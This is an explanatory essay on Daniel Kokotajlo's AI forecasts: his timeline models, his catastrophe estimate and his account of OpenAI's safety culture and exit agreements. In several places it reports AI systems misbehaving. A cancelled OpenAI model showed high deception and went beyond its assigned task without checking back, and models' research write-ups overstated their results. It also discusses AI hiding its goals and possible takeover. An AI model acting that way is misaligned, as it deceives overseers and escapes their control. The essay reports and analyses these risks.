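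By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same team, put the speed at 70 to 90 percent. Reality may not have caught up, because the team had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmarks. The team judged the scenario's account of early 2026, "Coding Automation", to be very accurate. The account of mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate, since the Chinese government did not appear to have merged the country's AI projects. The team's biggest error was in predicting how much attention the public would pay to AI, at least as measured by the survey it had chosen. AI was also speeding up AI research much less than predicted, partly because the team had overestimated the speed-up at the start.

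Outside checks are broadly favourable but less precise. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found the predictions for mid-2025 about a month late, and noted that these were the easiest to verify. The *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), which a consultant in Hamburg runs with help from AI agents, follows 53 predictions. In April 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track and 4 as behind. The other 22 showed only early signs of coming true or could not yet be tested.

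The tracker also found that dangerous capabilities were arriving early while most others were late. Its main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown security flaws in software. The tracker matches this with Agent-2, the AI hacker that the scenario places in early 2027, which makes the real event almost a year early. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) instead matches it with a passage about Agent-1 in late 2025, which would make it a few months late. FutureSearch's forecasters had been more sceptical than Kokotajlo in 2025 and now found the parallels unnerving, but they admitted that a story is hard to score for accuracy.

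### From chatbots to catastrophe

These results are a good reason to listen to Kokotajlo about what AI will be able to do in the next year or two. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that someone who has predicted AI milestones well will probably do so again, as long as the milestones are clearly defined and matter outside a test.

The step from there to catastrophe is much larger. Someone might think there is a 50 percent chance of superintelligence within some period, and a 10 percent chance that it leads to catastrophe if it comes, which makes the total risk 5 percent. If Kokotajlo's record persuaded them to raise the first number to 90 percent, the total would rise to only 9 percent. To get anywhere near 70 percent, they would also have to accept his views on alignment and on how people will behave, and his record is much weaker evidence for those.

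Events so far also offer little evidence for his view over the main alternative. Both sides expect AI to be broadly a normal technology until far more capable systems arrive, so correct predictions about the period before then can't settle who is right about what follows.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare the problem to a successful election forecaster announcing that aliens will land within a year. His election record is no reason to believe him. Kokotajlo's case is stronger because several steps in his argument can be checked before any catastrophe, such as whether AI systems learn to hide their goals and whether companies keep using a system after finding signs that it is deceptive. A run of correct predictions about those steps would support his estimate far more than another correct revenue forecast, but so far he has only a few.

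### Who leaves and who stays

Many people also trust Kokotajlo because he is a former insider, but people who resign in protest are not a random sample of a company's staff. If 10 of a company's 100 employees put the risk at 70 percent and the other 90 put it at 5 percent, the average is 11.5 percent. If five of the worried employees then resign and give interviews, the public hears 70 percent, while the average among those who remain falls to about 8 percent.

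People who stay at an AI company have motives to think the risk is lower. Many own shares that will be worth a great deal if the company succeeds, and believing that their work may kill people is unpleasant. Some worried people stay because they hope to make the company safer. Evan Hubinger still works at Anthropic, so his warning is hard to dismiss as either a protest or a sales pitch.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes similar selection effects outside the companies. People often go into AI research because they believe AI will change the world, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Among AI safety researchers, a high p(doom) can become a sign of commitment. Few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, even though it paid them to persuade others, so their estimates may mostly reflect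 what they believed beforehand.

Kokotajlo seems to fit this pattern. He gave an estimate of 65 percent in 2021, before he joined OpenAI, so his time there can't be the main source of the number. What he saw inside is better evidence about how OpenAI makes decisions than about whether alignment will fail. He was willing to give up a lot of money to speak freely, which is a good reason to think he is sincere, but he could still be wrong. He also now runs an organisation whose work matters more if the danger is real. None of this shows that his estimate is too high, since people can join a worried group because the worry is justified. But it does mean that the number of former employees who agree with him is weak evidence that he is right.

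### What 50, 70 or 90 percent would change

Many decisions would be the same whether the risk is 50, 70 or 90 percent. Suppose a slowdown would halve the risk, and count the harm of a catastrophe as 100 units. The slowdown then prevents 25 units of harm if the risk is 50 percent, 35 if it is 70 percent, and 45 if it is 90 percent. Anyone who thinks the slowdown would itself do less than 25 units of harm should support it in all three cases. But if the risk is 1 percent, the slowdown prevents only half a unit, so the gap between Kokotajlo's estimate and the superforecasters' matters much more than the gap between 70 and 90 percent.

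The exact number matters more for desperate measures. A plan to stop the AI race by force might have a 60 percent chance of ending in an equally terrible disaster, such as a world war. Someone who puts the risk of continuing the race at 50 percent should reject the plan. At 70 percent, the plan looks slightly better than doing nothing, and at 90 percent, much better. An estimate as rough as Kokotajlo's is a poor basis for such a choice, because a small error could reverse the answer.

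Even an accurate p(doom) wouldn't be enough to choose a policy, because a government also needs to know how much each measure would lower the risk. Kokotajlo and Greenblatt, for example, disagree widely about the risk of a race but nearly agree on how much it would help if the leading company spent its lead on safety. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that measures are easier to assess with asteroids, where one can compare the danger if people do nothing with the danger if they try to deflect the asteroid. AI has no such baseline, since companies already work on making their systems controllable so they can sell them.

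## How soon AI research will be automated

Kokotajlo has changed his forecast of when powerful AI will arrive far more often than his estimate of the risk. Between 2018 and the end of 2022, he moved his median date for AGI about four decades earlier, to 2027. He kept it there for two years, moved it later during 2025, to the end of 2030, and moved it earlier again in 2026.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists most of these dates, which refer to several different milestones. An automated coder is AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. To fully automate AI research, AI also has to choose worthwhile experiments and learn from the results, a skill the team calls research taste. "Expert-level AI" in the table is AI at least as good as the top human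 experts at virtually all mental work, the team's current definition of AGI.

| Stated in | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Machines match human intelligence | About 2070 |
| Early 2020 | Machines match human intelligence | About 2050 |
| November 2020 | The "point of no return" | 2030 |
| August 2021 | AGI | 2029 |
| November 2023 | AI can do 99% of fully remote jobs | 2027 |
| June 2024 | AGI | 2027 |
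| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| November 2025 | AGI | About 2030 |
| January 2026 | Expert-level AI | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Expert-level AI | About mid-2029 |
| July 2026 | Full automation of AI research | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superintelligence | 2027, by Patel's account |

The first two dates are rough, because at the time Kokotajlo had given only the probability that machines would match people by 2040 (30 percent, then 40). The last date is Patel's summary of what Kokotajlo expects and may not strictly be a median.

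Part of the apparent change in Kokotajlo's forecast between January and July 2026 comes from switching milestones. December 2030 was his date for expert-level AI, and the end of 2028 was his date for full automation of AI research, which should come first. His view therefore changed by less than the two years between those dates. Newspapers made a similar mistake when his dates slipped in 2025. The AI Futures Project complained that several of them had compared 2027, the team's most likely year, with a later median, and had mistaken Eli Lifland's dates for Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's own median slipped by about two and a half years in nine months. The Irish Examiner's headline, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, was also wrong, because the dates were for AGI and he had given none for the destruction of humanity.

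By the time AI 2027 was published, Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved to a later year, but the scenario kept its original date. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says that 2027 was the median when the writing began, and that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting.

Kokotajlo moved his forecast to 2028 mainly because of an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing. It starts from the date when AI will master a test of research engineering, then adds time for each gap between doing well on the test and doing the real job. Kokotajlo suspected that he found this convincing partly because companies were gaining less than before from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Later in 2025 he moved his forecast again, because events were happening more slowly than in the scenario.

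### Measuring AI by the length of a task

The evidence that has moved his dates most since then comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly programming tasks, runs an AI model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with an eight-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours, though the model itself may take more or less time. METR also calculates a stricter version for an 80 percent success rate.

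Time horizons have grown exponentially for years, so a forecaster can extend the trend to estimate when AI could replace programmers. If a model now succeeds 80 percent of the time on one-hour tasks, and an automated coder has to manage tasks that take a working year, or about 2,000 hours, the horizon has to double 11 times. That would take five years if it doubles every five and a half months, or three years and eight months if it doubles every four months.

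In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that he cut his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four, after METR revised its tests and several new models kept up the fast pace. He also cut the 80 percent horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone brings the forecast forward by about six months.

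His dates are earlier than a constant doubling time would give, because he thinks the doublings will speed up. AI that is better than people at everything will succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon must eventually become infinite, and exponential growth at a steady rate never reaches infinity. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10 percent less time than the one before, then 11 doublings take about 27 months, and an infinite number would take 40 months.

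The forecast depends heavily on this assumption. In December 2025, when Kokotajlo changed only this assumption and used a steady exponential, his model's date for an automated coder came out five years later, in 2034. With a steady exponential and the faster doubling time of recent models, the date was 2030. He also listed some weaknesses in the measurements. The people who set the human times for METR's longer tasks were more highly skilled, and a quirk of the curve-fitting means that a model can get better at some tasks and end up with a shorter horizon. Nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder would need. Kokotajlo wondered whether a month might be enough or whether it would take 100 years.

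METR's tasks may no longer show whether the trend is faster than exponential. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) warned that the tasks might not reliably measure horizons longer than about eight hours. By July 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, the faster growth that AI 2027 predicted seemed to be happening, but the best models had mastered so many of METR's tasks that it was hard to tell.

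### The faults in the 2025 model

The blogger titotal made the main technical criticism of the dates in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). Among other things, titotal disputed the assumption that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, arguing that the resulting curve fits METR's past measurements poorly and gives an early date almost regardless of how capable AI is now. In the example above, a model that started with a one-minute horizon instead of a one-hour horizon would reach a working year only about six months later. If every doubling took four months, the delay would be about two years.

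Kokotajlo's team accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model, but kept the accelerating curve because it argued that AI will eventually handle tasks of any length. That argument is sound, but it shows only that the curve must bend upward at some point, not that it will do so by 2027 or by how much. In July 2025, Lifland moved his median forecast for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

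The team then found larger faults itself. In December 2025, AI Futures Project published a replacement, the *AI Futures Model*. It extends the time-horizon trend to an automated coder, allowing for changes in computing power and staff and for the help AI already gives researchers. It then estimates how fast AI's research taste improves until AI can replace every human researcher, and how much progress speeds up after that. With Lifland's settings, the date for a superhuman coder (a slightly stronger milestone than an automated coder) moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

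About two of those five years came from the old model's overestimate of how much AI would speed up its own development before it could fully automate coding. The model treated software progress as though it never got harder, and a bug exaggerated the help from intermediate systems. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year. The old model also left out the computing power that experiments need, and including it added about another year. The remaining year came from new estimates, including slower growth in 80 percent time horizons than the team had expected.

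Most of the delay came from repairing the model rather than from events in the world. titotal was therefore largely right to advise against relying on the 2025 models. The change also shows that a forecast can look like a calculation and still move by years when someone checks the code.

Kokotajlo had made some allowance for this. In December 2025 he wrote that he didn't trust the new model very much, but trusted it more than any other single method. Its results clashed with his intuition that an automated coder couldn't be more than five years away, but he mostly went with the model. Three months later, he had moved back towards his intuition.

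The new model also projected slower progress after coding is automated, and the speed of that progress may matter more for the risk than the date of automation. In the 2025 model, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 70 percent as long as the one before. In the new one, with Lifland's median settings and no improvement except in research taste, each doubling took 20 percent longer than the one before, because the difficulty of finding good ideas grew faster than AI's ability to find them. In 38 percent of the simulations, the doublings still sped up. Kokotajlo thinks fast progress is somewhat more likely than the model's results suggest, and he trusts the model less on this question than on dates.

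### Programming speed and revenue

In August 2026 the team added two other ways of estimating when an automated coder will arrive. Its favourite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* extrapolates the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, thought that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The time remaining is then

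5 × log₂[(20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)] = 21 months,

which gives about May 2028.

The forecast's weak point is its estimate of the present uplift. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 gave an average of 4. Starting from 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030, and starting from 4 moves it to autumn 2027. People who use AI all day may well overestimate how much it helps them, but Kokotajlo's team points out that this affects the trend only if the bias is growing. The employees' estimates had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, partly because the later survey concerned an unusually strong model. The team corrected for this.

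Kokotajlo also makes a simpler argument, based on revenue. He told 80,000 Hours that automating the whole economy would be worth something like $40 trillion a year, and that AGI would arrive when revenue was still much lower. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and at that rate it would reach $10 trillion in two years. He doesn't expect that growth to continue. But OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, and if it only triples each year, it will pass $10 trillion in 2031.

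AI companies' revenue growth is weak evidence about capabilities. The AI Futures Project itself noted that every previous fast-growing technology industry has eventually levelled off, and that nobody knows what revenue would correspond to AGI. A company can also earn more by raising its prices or by using a larger share of its computing power to serve customers. But the trend counts against the view that AI systems are good at tests and useless at work, since customers would not keep paying for useless systems.

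Estimates based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date for an automated coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. He chose the inputs for all three without first working out the results, but someone who already expects AI in 2028 may still choose numbers that lead there. AI Futures Project admitted that its forecasters might have been unconsciously biased in this way. In a cruder check, Kokotajlo calculated that the automated coder of AI 2027 would arrive in mid-2027 if events kept running at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60 percent.

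Many forecasters moved their dates again in the autumn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes a wave of revisions after a new METR report, including one by the AI Futures Project. Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that experts who had expected superintelligence much later say it could arrive in 2027.

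People who follow the same evidence still disagree widely. Patel reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent, and that Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* in 2026, raised his estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, but only from about 15 percent to just under 30. Lifland's dates also remain later than Kokotajlo's. A reader of the August update noted that the two had not converged even though Kokotajlo's median was now within two and a half years, and the reply, apparently Lifland's, called this "somewhat concerning". One would expect two colleagues who share a model to converge if the evidence were becoming decisive.

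### What AI agents can already do in research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November 2026, estimates how often the company's AI agents complete research tasks without help. In October they completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They did better at monitoring training runs (79 percent) than at writing code that serves models to users (25 percent).

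This is fast progress on real work, but it is far from full automation. If agents did 46 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest as before, the work would go about 1.9 times as fast. For a speed-up of 20, Kokotajlo's threshold for an automated coder, agents would have to do 95 percent of it. Longer projects are also harder, because an agent that succeeds at 46 percent of short tasks would complete ten in a row less than one time in a thousand, unless it or a person caught the mistakes. But the success rate doubled in seven months, and if that trend holds, it won't stay at 46 percent for long.

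The company's researchers also chose which tasks to give the agents. They presumably picked tasks with a clear goal, and still decided themselves which tasks were worth doing.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tested something closer to that decision. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, from October 2026, it asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated what they had done. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

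Epoch's result is some evidence against one part of Kokotajlo's argument. He expects AI research to be easy to automate because it is fairly easy to see which experiments worked. In this test the models could measure their success, but they still found little of the improvement. However, this was a single task, and human researchers also fail to invent most of the good methods that their colleagues invent. Early results from a group called P-Zero Research, cited by the AI Futures Project, give Kokotajlo's view some support. The group found that Claude Opus 5 had about as much research taste as human experts on tasks where the answer can be checked.

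Greenblatt's forecast fits this mixture best. He expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take people years or even decades, as long as the results are easy to check and the work doesn't require many new ideas. He still thought full automation of AI research by 2028 was unlikely. Companies can automate a large share of their programming without replacing the people who decide what to try. Kokotajlo's date of 2028 is therefore plausible, and so are dates several years later.

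### Why the 70 percent stayed put

Kokotajlo's estimate was about 70 percent when his median for AGI was 2027, after the median moved later to December 2030, and after it moved earlier again. He argued in 2021 that catastrophe is more likely if AGI arrives early, so one might expect his estimate to have fallen when the median moved later.

The dip could have been too small to notice. In December 2025 his forecast was very spread out, with a 9 percent chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6 percent chance that AGI would not exist even in 2050. Moving the middle of such a wide forecast by two years doesn't change most of it. Suppose the risk is 80 percent if AGI arrives by the end of 2030 and 60 percent if it arrives later. If both are equally likely, the total is 70 percent. If the chance of the early date rises to 70 percent, the total becomes

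0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 60% = 74%,

and anyone would still call that "something like 70%". If the risks were 90 and 40 percent, the same change would raise the total from 65 to 75 percent, which would be harder to miss. So a moderate link between dates and risk fits his statements, while a very strong one would need something else to cancel it out.

Kokotajlo has also given a reason why later AI might not be much safer. The world keeps building data centres, so if AI research is automated later, it will have far more computing power to run on, and the step to superintelligence could be extremely fast. If he is even partly right, a delay would give people more time to prepare but less time to react once research is automated. But he said only that part of him believes this, and his own model's simulations tend to show the opposite, with faster progress when automation comes early.

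Kokotajlo's estimate falls to about 15 percent under the ten-year slowdown that governments deliberately impose in AI 2040. Nearly all of that reduction must come from how people use the time, because his estimate did not visibly change when his forecasts slipped by two and a half years. Since August 2026, his team has forecast only how soon each milestone would arrive if nobody slowed AI down, so a later date means that the technology looks harder, not that anyone has become more careful.

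Other news could have offset the changes in Kokotajlo's dates. Under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a reader asked how the authors' p(doom) had changed. Either Kokotajlo or Lifland, it seems, replied that the news had been mostly bad on governance and mostly good on the technical side, and that the two roughly cancelled out. He thought companies would build AGI more hastily than he had expected in 2022, but that researchers had made steady progress in understanding the inside of AI systems and had a decent chance of building an honest automated researcher to help with alignment. This could explain why Kokotajlo's estimate stayed the same over several years. It explains the past two years less well, because his dates moved later and then earlier, and the other news would have had to change direction each time to keep his estimate the same.

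In the same answer, the writer first admitted to not tracking p(doom) closely or thinking about it as much as about timelines. If Kokotajlo wrote it, that largely explains why he publishes his dates to the month and his risk as a round number.

His figures from 2021 also suggest that the estimate was never very exact. He gave a 30 percent chance that AI would arrive by 2035 and cause a catastrophe. He put the chance of such AI at 60 percent by 2035 and 77 percent by 2070, so later arrivals could add at most 17 points, for a total of 47 percent. His overall estimate was 65 percent. Even if he chose cautious numbers for the separate steps, an estimate that can differ by 18 points from its own parts could easily stay the same when the expected date moves by two years. Imprecision and a moderate dependence on dates are together enough to explain the record.

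## How AI companies have behaved

Kokotajlo expects AI companies to follow their incentives when those conflict with caution. If he expected them to stop when they found signs that a system was dangerous, his estimate would be much lower. He formed this view largely at OpenAI, where he worked from 2022 to 2024. Journalists and courts have since published documents that support part of his account, but much of the rest is his memory of what colleagues said and expected. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of its newest model because of how the model behaved in safety tests, which doesn't fit his view very well.

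### The exit agreement

When Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, OpenAI asked him to sign exit papers that included a non-disparagement clause. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post from soon after the terms became public, quotes from the agreement. Employees who signed promised not to disparage OpenAI to anyone and to keep the terms secret "now and forever", and they were liable for any damages OpenAI suffered if they broke either promise. Because of the secrecy clause, outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee had no complaints or had promised not to voice any.

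Refusing to sign was expensive, because OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity. Kokotajlo's vested equity, the part he had already earned, was worth about $2 million, and he thought it probably made up at least 85 percent of his family's wealth. In a statement that Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024) reprints, he said the paperwork and the company's messages made it clear that he would lose it within 60 days if he refused. He and his wife thought hard about it. He then told OpenAI that he couldn't sign because he considered the policy unethical, and the company accepted his decision. (He was still under the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, so he wasn't free to tell everything he knew.)

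Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed the terms on 17 May 2024. According to the passage quoted in Willison (2024), the ban on criticism lasted for life, and even admitting that the agreement existed violated it. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the provision should never have been in any document, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, a blog post about Piper's reporting, reprints his statement.

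Piper published a second story four days later, with leaked documents that made Altman's statement harder to accept. Hasnain, another blogger who quotes the story, notes that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it only about a month earlier. But Kwon had signed a separation letter telling employees they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their equity. Altman's signature was on the April 2023 papers that set up the company handling OpenAI's equity, and Business Insider reports that several passages gave that company very broad powers.

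Gizmodo took the documents as a sign that Altman did know. That is possible, but chief executives sign many long legal documents without reading every page. If he didn't read these, he was careless about terms that could cost his staff millions of dollars, which is also worrying.

The documents also show that in two cases Vox reviewed, OpenAI pressured people by giving them seven days to decide. When one of them refused and found a lawyer, the company stopped saying it could cancel his equity and instead said it could prevent him from selling it.

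OpenAI changed its exit papers and wrote to former employees to release them from the clause. Kokotajlo kept his equity. At first it was unclear how many people the company had released. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, and only five had said publicly that they were free. But the secrecy clause distorted that count too. Jeremy Schlatter, a former employee, said he hadn't mentioned his own release because he still wasn't allowed to admit that the agreement existed. Some of the emails said only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than cancelling it. Piper, who had stayed in touch with about half a dozen of the people affected, was nevertheless confident that the company had retracted it widely.

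It is also unclear how much criticism the agreement suppressed. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, signed it when she left OpenAI. She said that the threat to her equity never affected her decisions and that the agreement was probably unenforceable. In her experience, ordinary confidentiality agreements and the wish to stay on good terms with the companies did more to keep researchers quiet.

The documents show that for about five years OpenAI put severe financial pressure on departing employees not to criticise it. Kokotajlo complained that the company changed course only under public pressure. That fits his view that companies follow their incentives, but it also shows how quickly publicity can change those incentives, since OpenAI abandoned the policy within about a week of the first article. However, dropping a contract clause is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing work on a model while rivals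 catch up.

### His account of life inside

Kokotajlo says that he joined OpenAI hoping it would invest much more in safety research as its systems became more capable, but that it never did. By his account, colleagues in 2022 expected the company to pause and make sure its systems were safe once it came close to automating AI research, but that expectation had faded by 2024.

This recollection is more directly relevant to his forecast than anything in the exit papers, because it concerns the most important decision in AI 2027. It is also much harder to check. The colleagues he talked to about pausing probably worked mostly on safety and governance, and they may never have represented management's views. If many of them later resigned, the expectation would have become less common among the remaining staff even if nobody had changed their mind.

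Kokotajlo told the New York Times that in 2023 he urged Altman to "pivot to safety" and spend more effort on guarding against the risks. He said Altman claimed to agree, but nothing much changed. Goldman (2024) reports in *Exodus at OpenAI* that Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on employees who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what was appropriate to publish. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 and he returned within days, three safety-focused board members lost their seats. Kokotajlo said this "sort of sealed the deal", though he admitted he had no access to what was happening behind the scenes.

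He also thought OpenAI had abandoned a 2022 plan for regulating AI. Under the plan, companies would study the long-term risks, promise to take certain steps if their systems became dangerous enough, and let legislators use those promises as a template. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models, and Kokotajlo saw this as a betrayal of the plan. Whether it was depends on whether OpenAI's objections to that particular bill were sincere. Kokotajlo and his former colleague William Saunders wrote that the objections did not seem to be "in good faith".

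Kokotajlo's public accusations in 2024 contained few specific incidents. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that his only concrete complaint in the New York Times article was about Microsoft. Some staff thought it had added an updated GPT-4 to its Bing search engine before testing the model properly, which Microsoft denied at the time. Confidentiality agreements may explain why he gave so few details, but readers can't count undisclosed evidence in his favor.

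Kokotajlo explains the companies' behavior without assuming that anyone is malicious. He told Goldman that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company depends on what most people there think and what they stand to gain. He therefore finds it unsurprising that each company concludes humanity would be better off if that company won the race. His explanation is psychologically plausible, and it also applies to the companies' critics.

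### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI more intelligent than people, and promised it, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved its members to other work. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

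*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team who said it never received anything close to 20 percent. OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests for extra computing power. Most of the sources said the problem worsened after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, in which Sutskever had taken part, but one said it had existed from the start. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later put the team's share at about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

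The pledge was vague enough to leave OpenAI a defence. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and nearly all of the rest in the fourth. A share of 1 to 2 percent in the first year would technically have fit the last reading. But OpenAI disbanded the team before the first year was over, so the team could not have received the rest later.

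The pledge would also have become cheaper to keep, because it was a share of the computing power secured by July 2023, not of everything OpenAI obtained later. Suppose, for illustration, that the company's computing power tripled every year. After two years, 20 percent of the old amount would be

20% ÷ 3² = 2.2%

of the new total. A company that won't set aside that much for a problem it has itself called a possible threat to humanity's survival is unlikely to give up a year's lead for it.

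OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, publicly thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI had to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They put more weight on rigorously testing models under development than on theories about future ones. Many researchers would agree that studying real systems is more informative. That belief would also be convenient for a company that wanted to sell those systems, and it doesn't explain why OpenAI promised the computing power.

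More safety researchers left over the summer. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Goldman that of roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety, only about 16 remained. John Schulman, another co-founder, was among those who had left. Kokotajlo didn't think they had coordinated, and described them as "people sort of individually giving up".

These figures are his own estimate, made from outside the company four months after he left. He couldn't say why everyone had left, and some may have gone because another company offered them a better job. He also said that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could continue similar work. In reply, a spokesperson said OpenAI was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", almost word for word what the company had told the New York Times in June. OpenAI had also set up a committee to advise its board on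 safety and security, and appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to the board. Neither step replaced the researchers who had left, but both are some evidence that the company had not stopped caring about safety altogether.

The case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team whom OpenAI fired in 2024, is less clear. As *OpenAI #8* summarises his account, he wrote a memo warning that the company's secrets were poorly protected from spies, and sent it to the board after a serious security incident. He says OpenAI told him that the memo was the reason it fired him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI's official reason was that he had leaked information in a document he shared with outside researchers. His is the only detailed account, but if he is right, the company punished an employee for taking a safety concern to the board that was supposed to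 oversee it.

### The demand for a right to warn

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI or still did, and the four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

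The signatories argued that the companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have strong financial reasons to keep it to themselves. Whistleblower laws didn't help much, because they mostly cover illegal acts, and many of these risks were not yet regulated. The signatories asked the companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to prevent criticism about risk, to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked the companies not to punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

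OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and would keep talking to governments and others. Its statement did not address the four demands. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher speaking for himself, objected to the fourth. He thought it would let safety staff disclose whatever they liked, and that product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed, because her colleagues asked for her opinion on launches even though they knew she might delay them. Mowshowitz, who sympathised with the signatories, also thought the fourth demand went too far.

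The letter is better evidence of a lack of oversight than of misconduct. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he had no particular warning about any employer and signed because he thought companies that build AGI should have to earn the public's trust. But four people at OpenAI were worried enough to sign and didn't feel safe using their names, less than a month after the company promised to change its exit terms.

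### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported what it had done.

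In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for scrapping the model and for recently pausing work on other models over similar concerns. OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. In November OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. A company that always put revenue first would presumably have released the model with a reassuring note about known limitations.

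Someone who agreed with Kokotajlo should therefore change their mind a little. Suppose they were 70 percent sure that OpenAI would put profit before safety whenever the two conflicted. Suppose also that such a company would still cancel a model like this 30 percent of the time, for ordinary business reasons, while a careful company would do so 90 percent of the time. After the cancellation, they should be

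(0.7 × 30%) ÷ (0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 90%) = 44%

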